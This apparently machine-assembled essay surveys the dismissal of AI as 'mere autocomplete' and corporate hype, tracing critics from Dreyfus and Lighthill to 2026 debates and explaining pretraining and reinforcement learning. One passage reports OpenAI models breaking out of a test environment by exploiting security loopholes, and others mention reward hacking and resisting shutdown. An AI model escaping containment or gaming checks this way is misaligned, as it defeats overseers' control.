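# The dismissal of AI as mere autocomplete and as a cover for corporate greed

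## What the dismissal claims and how it differs from other views

Most of what companies now sell as artificial intelligence (AI) is built on language models, which are programs trained on text to assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. The best-known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. A common view among critics is that such programs are a form of autocomplete and will never do anything impressive, that the excitement about them serves companies and investors, and that talk of a future AI catastrophe is science fiction. Together, these claims make up the dismissal of AI, or "the dismissal" for short.

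Castor and Gerard (2023), two writers known for criticizing cryptocurrency, made the whole argument in a few paragraphs. They wrote that the main risk, as with crypto, came from gullible people and "lying grifters". They said that "mashing the autocomplete button" would not destroy humanity, and they traced the doom scenarios to old stories about robot slave revolts. They did not call an AI takeover impossible, but they considered it absurdly far from present technology. In *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*, Cory Doctorow similarly mocked enthusiasts who expect their "spicy autocomplete machine" to wake up. Doctorow, who writes science fiction, insisted that the job does not involve predicting the future.

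There is a serious argument behind the jokes. Casey Newton, a technology journalist who rejects the view, summarised its technical and financial part in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in December 2024. The argument is that language models predict text and do not understand concepts as people do, and that making them bigger has begun to bring smaller gains. It holds that these limits are permanent because they come from the method itself, so most people will never pay for the products and investors will probably never get their money back. A fair-minded holder of the view would add that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the early days of their field, a habit that Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes partly to vague theory and partly to opportunism. Someone who has watched several rounds of such promises, and who sees how much money now depends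 on the latest one, has a decent reason to discount the promise of a superhuman machine, and the same reasoning applies to warnings about one.

### The three claims and what would test them

The dismissal combines claims that need different evidence. The capability claim is that current AI only predicts text and will never accomplish anything impressive. Checking the first part, which is about mechanism, requires studying how engineers train a model and what happens inside it while it produces an answer. The second part is a forecast, and the relevant evidence is test results, predictions that people recorded beforehand, and measured effects on work. A single impressive achievement would refute the forecast, provided both sides had agreed in advance what would count as impressive, but no number of failures could prove it.

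Old examples make poor tests, though. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a prominent critic of language models, used to publish questions that OpenAI's early models got absurdly wrong. Newton pointed out that GPT-4, released in 2023, got them right. Marcus replied that models often train on the exact examples that critics have published and then miss slight variations. Whether or not he is right about those questions, a fair test has to use new ones, because a model may have trained on the published ones.

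The interest claim is that AI, or the excitement about it, mainly serves as a cover for the aims of companies and investors. The evidence for this claim lies in company records of what executives told investors, regulators and staff, and of what the company then did. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists several ways in which even talk of human extinction can help a technology company. It can make the product sound powerful, attract recruits and investment, and steer lawmakers towards rules that burden smaller competitors. However, these benefits do not prove that a company warns of extinction for its own gain, and a warning given for that reason could still be correct.

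The fiction claim is that talk of future AI catastrophe is science fiction. Nobody can observe the future, so the evidence has to be indirect: whether each step in the argument for catastrophe holds up, how models behave in experiments that give them a chance to deceive, and what happened in past incidents. A scenario's resemblance to a novel is weak evidence either way. Scott Aaronson observed in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that writers have produced thousands of stories about AI, so whichever future arrives, someone will find an old story that "called it exactly right".

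The capability claim is the most important of the three because it supports the other two. If it is true, no AI of the current kind will ever be strong enough to seize control, and something other than the technology's promise must explain the enormous investment. The interest claim offers that explanation. The other two claims give the capability claim little support in return, since a company can exaggerate a product that works, and a powerful machine may turn out to be easy to control. The interest claim can even conflict with the capability claim, because an employer who wants to replace staff with AI, rather than just blame AI for a layoff, needs a program that can do at least part of their work.

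Many critics hold only one or two of the claims. Dave Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, calls AI real and the hype manufactured, so he makes the interest claim but not the capability claim. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in what became known as the Hugging Face hack, a 2026 article from the University of Sydney rejected any talk of an awakening superintelligence, while granting that AI "vastly exceeds us at some tasks". It argued that the models simply exploited security loopholes to solve the test they had been set, and that OpenAI's security failed. That comes close to the fiction claim, but it assumes that the models are capable. Marcus told Newton that AI "WILL DEFINITELY improve", but he doubts that more data and computing power alone can carry generative AI, the family of programs that produce text and images, much further.

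### What "predicting text" means

A language model works on tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Ordinary software then picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the model practises on a vast stock of existing text. Aaronson described the procedure for GPT-3, an OpenAI model with about 175 billion adjustable numbers, or weights: take a large fraction of the text on the open internet and play a game of guessing the next word, trillions of times. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, "sofa" 0.3 and "moon" 0.1. (A real model spreads its probability over many thousands of tokens.) The training program looks up the word that actually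 comes next and computes a loss:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

If the word in the text is "mat", the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If it is "moon", the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. The program then changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

Now suppose that in the training text "mat" follows these words six times in ten, "sofa" three times and "moon" once. A model whose probabilities match these frequencies has an average loss of about 0.90, the lowest possible, while a model that gives each word one third averages 1.10. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to match how often people write things, and to this extent the comparison with autocomplete is sound. Whether a program that starts out this way must remain limited is a separate dispute.

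Developers now also train models with reinforcement learning, which fits the comparison with autocomplete less well because it rewards whole answers or actions that succeed, not matches to existing text. Suppose a model is asked "What is 17 × 24?" and writes four complete attempts, each with its own working. A checking program compares the final numbers with 408 and gives 1 to the one correct attempt and 0 to the others. In one common version of the method, the training program subtracts the average reward of 0.25, which leaves +0.75 for the correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the correct attempt more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. The reward doesn't depend on whether a person ever wrote that working. If the checker looks only at the final number, the reward doesn't depend on whether the working was sensible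 either, which is a weakness of the method. The model still produces one token at a time, so "it predicts the next token" remains a fair description of its output, but after this stage its probabilities no longer simply estimate what a person would have written next.

An agent is a language model that a developer has connected to tools and runs in a loop to carry out tasks with many steps. If a user asks it to repair a faulty program, the model produces a command to open a file. Other software runs the command and adds the result to the model's text. The model then produces the next command, perhaps an edit and then a test, until the program works or the time runs out. The text the model predicts therefore has effects outside the chat window. In 2022 Aaronson could still describe GPT-3 as a system that forgot everything between sessions and could not form any intention beyond predicting the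 next token, though he expected such limits to change soon.

### Catastrophe, present harms and "normal technology"

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023) says that serious people hold this fear, even though it sounds like science fiction, and that they include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers most responsible for modern AI.

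Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, breaks their reasoning into premises, none of which requires a machine that hates anyone. The premises are that people can build a machine vastly superior to humans in the abilities relevant to taking over the world, that they could do so in the not-too-distant future, and that unless they make sure its goals match human values, it may develop different goals and put those first. Häggström, a mathematician, supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced the human brain through crude trial and error, and that it would be bizarre if that brain were the best one possible. He bases the premise about goals on two older ideas, that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence and that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources. A program without a robot body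 could still act by persuading or deceiving people. Häggström, who places himself on the side of AI safety research, admits that the premise about goals "is not literally proven" and that the timing is very uncertain, but he thinks it foolish to ignore the argument.

If the capability claim is true, this argument fails because its premises about ability are false, at least for AI of the current kind. A critic of the argument who rejects the capability claim has to dispute something else, usually the premise about goals or the assumption that people would fail to keep control.

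The present-harms critique objects to harms AI does now, such as bias, surveillance, bad working conditions or false information, whatever AI may be able to do in the future. Its supporters tend to trace these harms to prejudice and inequality in society, which technology amplifies, and to hold developers responsible for what they build. Many of them also make the distraction claim, that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from these harms. The critique is easy to confuse with the dismissal because both camps complain about hype, but it does not need the capability claim. A hiring program, for example, can treat applicants unfairly however capable it is, so long as an employer relies on it.

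Some readers mistake the position of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, for scepticism about AI. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" even though both transformed the world. They distinguish four stages, in which a method is invented, products are developed from it, people and firms decide to adopt them, and their use gradually spreads through society. They find a speed limit at every stage. Electric power did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners rebuilt their plants around the production line. For current AI, they cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it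 accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they expect slow effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly. They suggested that readers who had come to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing may have missed the point. Like those who dismiss AI, they reject the idea of superintelligence, which they call incoherent or impossible depending on the definition. They also think that people can keep AI under control without first solving the problem of its goals.

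Kapoor and Narayanan's case is stronger on jobs than on attacks, because a criminal, unlike a firm, does not have to reorganise before gaining much from AI. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is "normal" at all. He accepts the economic half of their argument but thinks the dangers are abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They concede that misuse calls for a separate argument, about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and they do not expect a smooth transition. But they would put the effort into resilience, because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium and models that anyone can download trail the best ones by only months. This could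 include, for instance, paying experts to find security flaws and helping hospitals and schools that cannot defend themselves. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes their underlying claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without aligned goals.

The table shows how a typical holder of each of the four views would answer. Many people's views differ a good deal from these answers, most of all on capability among supporters of the present-harms critique.

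| View | How capable is AI, or how capable will it be? | Whom does it harm, and when? | Who or what does the harm? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dismissal | Weak now, and the method will keep it weak | Investors, workers and a misled public, now | Companies and promoters who exploit the hype | Discount both promises and warnings; watch what companies do |
| Present-harms critique | Capable enough to do damage where institutions rely on it; recent claims are often hype | People who face bias, surveillance or bad working conditions, now; disadvantaged groups most | Developers and users of AI, within unequal societies | Regulate current uses and hold developers accountable |
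| Concern about catastrophic risk | May come to exceed humans in the abilities that decide who is in control, perhaps within years | Potentially everyone, in a future that may be near | AI systems with goals of their own, and the people who build them without safeguards | Solve the problem of AI's goals; perhaps slow development |
| "AI as normal technology" | Powerful and improving, with large effects over decades; no superintelligence | Workers, citizens and poorly defended institutions, as use spreads | People and organisations that deploy AI badly or misuse it | Build resilience; govern deployment; avoid drastic restrictions |

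### Three maps of the camps

Several writers have tried to classify the people in this argument, and each places the dismissal differently. Aaronson was on leave from quantum computing to work on AI safety at OpenAI when he lectured at the University of Texas at Austin in November 2022, a couple of weeks before ChatGPT appeared. He described two communities that "despise each other". At one end of his spectrum, "AI ethics" people worry about racist software and about "greedy capitalist enterprises" that will use AI to grow even richer. At the other, "AI alignment" people worry that a superintelligent AI will kill everyone. He warned that he was oversimplifying radically.

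The dismissal as a whole has no place on Aaronson's spectrum, because the people at both ends think AI matters enough to worry about, while the dismissal treats it as a passing fad. A version of the claim about corporate greed does appear at the ethics end. The autocomplete claim comes up elsewhere in the lecture, where Aaronson discusses sceptics who call language models "stochastic parrots", a label from 2021 for systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning.

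Häggström thinks there is more truth in Aaronson's quip than he would like, but he describes the fields as differing mostly in emphasis. In his reading of the literature, the hostility is lopsided, with calls for the other side to leave the limelight coming overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. He adds a third camp, the accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. Bristow and colleagues object to the division into two camps. In the caricature they set out to debunk, the ethics camp rejects the hype and dismisses language models as "spicy autocorrect", which makes the critique of present harms and the dismissal the same view. They trace much of the real disagreement to the question of how likely people are to lose control of an AI system, and they list many other questions on which opinions cut across the camps.

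After a conference in Berkeley, Newton divided critics into those who say that AI "is fake and sucks", mostly outsiders, and those who think it "real and dangerous", mostly people who build or study it. He put himself in the second group. The dismissal closely matches the first group's view, at least in its claim about AI's capabilities and its expectation of a financial crash. To show that AI is real, Newton cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users at the time, the $250 billion that the industry planned to spend on infrastructure the following year, and uses ranging from detecting fraud to restoring a patient's lost voice. These uses are his strongest evidence. Heavy spending would also occur in a bubble, and Newton himself mentions that investors had misjudged clean technology and crypto.

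His division leaves out people who find AI real and dangerous because of what companies already do with it, as well as Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider it real and manageable. His essay also drew angry replies. Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, granted that parts of it were "dead-on" but called it one of the most poorly considered Newton had written. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* applied the interest claim to Newton's preferred camp, charging that the industry cultivates its own critics, who then obscure the root of the problem.

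The most detailed answer came within days from Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education and counts himself among the sceptics. In Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* he replaced Newton's first camp with nine groups, among them cognitive scientists, linguists, artists, teachers, scholars of technology and oppression, and people who enjoy finding out where the models break. One group contained only Marcus, who fits several of the others and is a friend of Riley's. For each of the other eight, Riley asked whether its members believe that AI is fake or that it sucks. He answered no for seven and "kind of" for the "neo-Luddite wing", where he put Castor and Gerard along with the journalists Ed Zitron and Brian Merchant. When he pressed Newton to name sceptics other than Marcus, Newton named Zitron and the newsletter by Castor and Gerard.

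If Riley is right, few published critics hold the full dismissal, and an argument that defeats it does not refute most of them. He offered the list as one member's impression, though at least one person on it, the programmer Simon Willison (2024), thought that "Technical AI Skeptics" sounded right for him. Riley leaves out the wider public, where the dismissal may be more common than among authors. He also sorts people largely by profession and concern, and his single question combines the capability claim with general dislike, so his groups do not show who holds the interest claim or the fiction claim. He lists Narayanan and Kapoor as sceptics of AI doom, but nine months later they told readers of their newsletter not to take them for AI sceptics.

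## What critics wrote, from 1965 to mid-2026

The capability claim is almost as old as AI research. The interest claim and the fiction claim became recognisable only in the 2010s, and the first widely read texts to combine all three appeared in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Before then, few writers who thought AI was weak also criticised companies, and many of the companies' critics assumed that their AI worked.

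### Early doubts about capability

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell headed an AI programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. RAND hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate the programme. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus got the job through his brother, a computer specialist at RAND.

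In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus compared forecasts about AI with what programs had done. A chess program by Newell, Simon and a colleague had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, which Dreyfus considered the field's clearest failure. A leading authority had praised a computer for finding a geometry proof that great mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who wrote around AD 300.

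Dreyfus thought these disappointments had a common cause. A strong chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising without checking the alternatives one by one, while a program has to search. People also distinguish what is essential in a problem from what is accidental, and they tolerate ambiguity, where a program must rely on trial and error or list every possibility. He concluded that digital computers could handle only two of four types of intelligent activity, and that the other two would need machines "of an entirely different sort".

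Dreyfus was right about the record, since no computer beat the reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. His explanation held up less well, because IBM's Deep Blue, which won that match, relied largely on searching enormous numbers of positions, a method Dreyfus had thought a poor substitute for a master's eye. Newell and Simon attacked the paper vigorously. Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) drafted a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which addressed, among other things, the charge that Simon had hidden his difficulties. Dreyfus had accused the researchers of confusion and exaggeration but not of greed, and he did not discuss whether machines might destroy anyone.

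In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes its simple rules, one of which swapped the pronouns in a user's statement and added a stock phrase, so that "You hate me" came back as "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and some psychologists wanted to use it to make therapy more widely available. Critics still use the term "ELIZA effect" for people's habit of attributing thought to a program that produces fluent language.

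Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, argues that nobody should give computers "tasks that demand wisdom". In a passage that Bender quotes, he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, if only as a sophisticated way of flipping coins. Critics of AI often claim him as a forerunner, but his argument differs from the dismissal. A better program would not refute it unless the program were wise, so the book has more in common with the present-harms critique than with the claim that AI will never do anything impressive.

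The early text with the greatest practical effect was Britain's *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973). The Science Research Council, which was receiving more and more AI grant applications, had asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's opinion. He divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between the two that consisted mainly of building robots. He found some respectable progress in the first two, but reported that progress on the bridge had been even more disappointing than elsewhere and that its researchers had trouble giving good reasons for the work. He suspected that people were drawn to building robots partly by literature, from medieval tales through *Frankenstein* to science fiction. Later critics would use the same stories to explain why people fear AI.

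The overview published with the report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Bender notes that funders in the United States had already made significant cuts after a 1966 report on machine translation. These cuts show that the doubts persuaded funders, but funders can be persuaded by a weak case. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited authors but no specific papers.

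Money played a small part in this criticism because AI had little private funding. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, that critics attacked the AI of the last century, which was mostly academic and funded by government grants, as empty hype. They attack today's commercial AI as all-powerful, biased and controlled by "big-tech oligarchs". The dismissal applies the older charge of empty hype to the companies that now own AI.

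### Killer robots and company interests, 2015–2018

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known early version of the fiction claim in 2015. He compared worrying about evil killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because he saw no realistic path from existing software to such robots and so no useful work to do on the problem. He also made the distraction claim, since he thought governments and industry should be discussing lost jobs instead. But he did not accept the capability claim, as he built AI himself and thought it would transform industry.

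Two years later the science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the fiction claim political in an essay for BuzzFeed News. He started from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang observed that technology companies already behave this way, pursuing growth without asking whether they should. He argued that when their executives imagine a superintelligent machine, they imagine capitalism without restraint. This may explain why the scenario occurs to executives, but it doesn't show that a machine with a badly chosen goal would behave any better than a company. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who wrote about AI for the socialist magazine Jacobin, reports in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism* that friends on the left tell him capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, which he finds "not exactly reassuring".

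The writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor gave the interest claim a new term, "fauxtomation", in her essay "The Automation Charade", published in the magazine Logic in 2018. She used it for supposed automation that depends on people the customer does not see. In her example, a restaurant customer marvelled that an app knew his order would be ready early, until the worker behind the counter explained that she had sent him the message. Taylor argued that employers also benefit from the threat of automation, because workers who believe a machine is about to replace them will ask for less. She based this argument on how work is organised, so it would apply regardless of how well the machine worked.

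### The claims come together, 2020–2023

In late 2020 Bender and several co-authors, some of them Google employees, finished a paper on the dangers of ever larger language models. It covered the models' energy use, the prejudices in text from the web, and how easily readers take fluent output for meaningful speech. Google asked Timnit Gebru, a co-author who helped lead its ethical AI team, to withdraw the paper or remove the employees' names. She set conditions, and the company announced it had accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. A few months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, for what it called breaches of its security rules.

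The paper came out in March 2021 and gave critics the label "stochastic parrots". It based its capability claim on the models' lack of any link to meaning, and it did not call talk of catastrophe science fiction. The dispute over the paper made the interest claim more believable to many people, because they saw a company get rid of researchers who had criticised the kind of product it was building, though this had no bearing on whether the label was accurate.

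The historian of technology Lee Vinsel published his essay on "criti-hype" in February 2021, during that dispute. He coined the word for criticism that depends on hype and spreads it. His examples included the film *The Social Dilemma* and Shoshana Zuboff's work on surveillance capitalism, which he thought accepted technology companies' boasts about controlling behaviour and merely presented that power as sinister. His targets were mostly academics and journalists, including people whom present-harms critics would count as allies. Haigh later applied the word to a warning that AI executives had signed. He wrote that an industry that calls its own products enormously dangerous, odd as that might seem, supports the idea that AI matters more than anything else. This use of the word allowed critics to treat warnings of catastrophe as marketing.

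Within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u", which Bender reads as an attempt to make the label less of an insult. In March 2023 Doctorow compared the excitement about AI to the crypto bubble and mocked the worship of autocomplete. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in support. Bender and her co-authors publicly rejected the letter, arguing that it focused on imaginary future dangers and repeated the industry's hype while AI was already causing harm.

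Chiang returned to the subject that May in "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?", an essay in The New Yorker. He proposed thinking of AI as a management consulting firm, which companies hire partly so they can blame someone else for unpopular decisions. He feared that corporations would use AI to destroy the environment and the working class for the sake of shareholders. Chiang made the interest claim with some force, but his argument depends on AI being useful to managers.

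The second letter, from the Center for AI Safety, came out at the end of the same month. Its single sentence called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it. According to Schneier on Security, both had spent years arguing with critics who doubted that a computer could ever match the human mind.

Castor and Gerard replied within days with the full dismissal. They supported the capability claim by describing ChatGPT as a program that continues text plausibly with no idea of truth, and so produces correct and false answers in the same way. They supported the interest claim by reporting that about 90% of the Center's funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose main funders had made their fortune in technology. They also noted that Altman had asked the US Senate to license large AI providers around the time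 he threatened to leave Europe over rules he disliked.

To illustrate the fiction claim, Castor and Gerard used a news story from that week in which an Air Force drone, in a simulated test, killed the operator who kept calling off its attacks. News outlets around the world repeated the story before it emerged that no such test had taken place and that a colonel had been describing a thought experiment. The story shows how eagerly the press takes up such tales, but it is weak evidence against the arguments of researchers who never relied on it. Similarly, the funding trail shows who paid for a campaign, but not whether the campaigners believed what they said. Castor and Gerard themselves called Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer to whom they trace the warnings, "completely sincere".

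Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna combined the same claims in a more academic style in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which also ran in the magazine's February 2024 issue. They compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, a toy that gives random answers, and denied that the models understand or reason. Companies, they argued, talked about extinction to distract regulators from wrongful arrests, wage theft and biased decisions. They said the "fantasy of all-powerful machines" rested on junk science from corporate laboratories. One of their examples was OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, which nobody could check because OpenAI would not disclose the data. The complaint about OpenAI's evidence was fair, but the secrecy also kept critics from showing that the claim was false.

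### How "autocomplete" became the usual put-down

The comparison has an innocent origin, since phone keyboards also guess the next word. As an insult, it is easier to understand than "stochastic parrot" because people know from their own phones how silly the suggestions can be. When Castor and Gerard called ChatGPT "stupendously scaled-up autocomplete", one of the first commenters praised the phrase and said he would remember it. But he thought their comparison with crypto was unfair, because he used AI in his own job and it worked.

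By the end of 2025 the phrase was standard. In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans quotes Doctorow calling AI "just a word guessing program" in a speech published that December. He found similar language in The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, and in a social media post with more than 70,000 likes. He thinks Bender is probably the person most responsible for the view. Her argument starts from a theory of meaning, but he thinks many who repeat it do not know this and believe it is based on measurements of what AI can do. He also notes that critics often use the words "just", "simply" and "only", and thinks the argument fails without them.

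### The fullest statements, 2025 and 2026

Bender and Hanna expanded their case into a book, *The AI Con*, in 2025. It mainly makes the interest claim, that AI is "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". They argue that people who promise a superhuman machine and people who fear one both help to sell it. They also say that "AI is always people", meaning the writers whose work companies take as training data and the badly paid workers who label it. They tell readers that AI will not replace their jobs but will make those jobs much worse.

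Kagan-Kans finds this last point almost Cubist, since it has managers trying to fill jobs with something that cannot do them. The position is odd but not contradictory. A manager who believes the sales pitch can fire translators, discover that the machine makes mistakes, and hire them back at a lower rate to correct its output. Bender reports that roughly this has happened to some translators. If this usually happens, though, employers who replaced staff should often end up paying people to do much of the old work.

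Bender's encyclopedia article, published by Oxford University Press in June 2026, is the most systematic version of this argument. She writes that "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label for a 1956 summer project, and that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She also argues that people understand language by working out what a speaker must have intended, which requires them to imagine a mind, and that they keep doing this when a machine has produced the words. Chatbots therefore give the impression of having a mind. Because companies sell chatbots, face recognition and protein-folding programs under one name, that impression lends credibility to products that have little to do with chatbots.

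The rest of the article considers what the idea of AI does for those who promote it. Bender argues that it hides labour, and she borrows Taylor's word for this. She argues that it also helps people avoid responsibility. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would serve as a minister and decide public tenders, supposedly to prevent corruption. Bender answers that if the decisions require judgment, elected officials are shirking their duty by leaving them to software. Finally, she argues that AI concentrates power in the companies that control data and computers. To support a comparison with colonial empires, she cites cheap labour, surveillance and the consumption of energy and water.

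These later sections draw on many documented cases and do not depend on whether language models are weak. The argument about capability has less support. Bender is right that a program for folding proteins and a program for playing chess are separate systems, but she also says that the systems behind all the functions she lists are purpose-built. A single language model can translate, write code and answer questions about chess, so not all of the apparent generality comes from the label. The fiction claim is now aimed at a different target. Bender criticizes technologists' promises, arguing that those who speak of thinking machines borrow the appeal of science fiction, and she spends little time on the arguments for catastrophe.

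### Disagreement among the critics, 2024–2026

Some of the sharpest objections to the dismissal came from people who dislike the AI industry. Molly White, a software engineer known for a website that catalogued crypto disasters, was hostile to the AI companies and doubted the technology's grander promises, but she rejected the claim that it is useless. In "AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?", published in April 2024, she wrote that she found the tools handy for proofreading and small programming tasks, though their work needed checking, like that of an inexperienced intern. She still concluded that these modest benefits did not justify the energy use, exploited labour and polluted information.

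The technologist Anil Dash, whom Castor and Gerard had cited as an ally in 2023, objected to the critics' tone. In a September 2025 post that Willison (2025) quoted, he wrote that he agreed with virtually every common critique of AI. But he thought that competing to phrase those critiques as scathingly as possible had done "zero to slow down adoption", and he asked for any tactic other than "condescending rants".

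By then other writers had begun to speak of denial. In January 2025 the statistician Nate Silver had singled out the left for its scepticism, according to Read's *The AI backlash backlash*. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk described several degrees of denial in the press, beginning with articles that portray chatbots as incompetent at basic tasks. An essay in The Philosophical Salon traced the position from the parrots paper to *The AI Con* and concluded that it might have made some sense two years earlier but no longer did. Bender and Hanna rejected the word "denial" in their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, because they thought it made opponents of AI sound frightened or badly informed. They argued that these opponents understand the industry's premise and refuse to accept it.

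In a February 2026 article, Kagan-Kans turned these scattered complaints into a public argument. He sympathised with some of the distrust, since the technology industry had recently promoted crypto and its executives build what they say might destroy the world. But he thought writers on the left had let their dislike of the companies determine their view of the technology. As a result, he argued, they were waiting for a bubble to burst when they could have been shaping regulation, public services or a basic income. He compared them to conservatives who used to point out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which is correct but doesn't measure how much heat the gas absorbs.

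Brian Merchant, whom Riley had placed in the "neo-Luddite wing" of AI scepticism, answered in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed to polls in which Americans were more worried than enthusiastic, local campaigns that had stopped data centres, popular state laws, and the actors and screenwriters who struck in 2023 partly over AI. This is good evidence that the left has influence. But Kagan-Kans had mainly complained that its intellectuals underestimate what AI can do, so both men could be right. Merchant himself told the Carnegie Endowment that he would "definitely not go so far" as to call AI useless, and he accepted that it can write code.

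Other replies were similarly divided. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, praised the rebuttals but agreed that progressives risked becoming irrelevant to a public that increasingly sees AI as revolutionary. Aftermath countered that people generally dislike AI and that businesses are forcing it on workers and customers. It also pointed out that Aaron Bastani, whose vision of automated communism Kagan-Kans had offered as an example, did not seem to support generative AI.

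In March 2026 the journalist Jesse Singal accused Bender and Hanna of letting moral outrage decide how useful they thought AI was. He had ridiculed Bender's suggestion that a writer who wanted a first idea of why Rome fell should ask a librarian instead of a chatbot. In *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, he apologised to librarians for caricaturing their work but kept the accusation. The political writer Osita Nwanevu had objected that whether AI can really think matters because it affects whether AI can be a doctor or only a doctor's tool. Singal replied that only performance matters for jobs, and that AI had already matched paid humans at some kinds of coding, translation and copy-editing. Nwanevu's objection would have been stronger if he had a definition of thinking that predicted which tasks AI would fail at, but he admitted he had none. Singal mostly offered examples, including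 ChatGPT's picture of an ape guarding a toaster, made in under 20 seconds.

The essayist Freddie deBoer asked Singal whether it was denial to point out that executives' short-term predictions keep failing, that models still invent facts, or that the internet never produced the economic growth its promoters had promised. Dreyfus made a similar argument in 1965, comparing forecasts with results without relying on a theory of meaning. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer explains the excitement about AI without appealing to greed, attributing it to discontent with modern life and people's wish to believe that they live in the most important of times. He had argued elsewhere that a truly large change would not need anyone shouting for attention. In *The left need sharper AI politics*, a New York Times columnist granted the point but replied that such a change might come as a flood, which is a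 reason to think about it beforehand.

By May 2026 the disagreement had reached elected politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders, whom Kagan-Kans had named as an exception on the left, hosted a panel on AI as an existential threat with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Bender and Hanna's podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026) was about what they called his "descent into doomerism".

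None of these writers could say how many people agreed with them. Kagan-Kans called the autocomplete view the baseline across much of the intellectual left, but his evidence was a selection of magazines, a few well-known authors and some popular posts. A historian who commented on his article replied that scholars in the humanities worry mainly about students who use chatbots before they have learned to write. Merchant's polls don't measure agreement either, because a person can worry about AI precisely because it works. The quotations do show who made which claims, and when. In autumn 2025, for instance, n+1 predicted that AI's rapid improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5", would stall, a forecast that could be checked against later models.

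## Arguments about next-word prediction and its limits

Many critics think the way engineers train a language model already shows what it cannot do, so they see no need to wait for later models before judging the capability claim. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the most careful argument of this kind about natural language understanding (NLU).

### The octopus and the parrot

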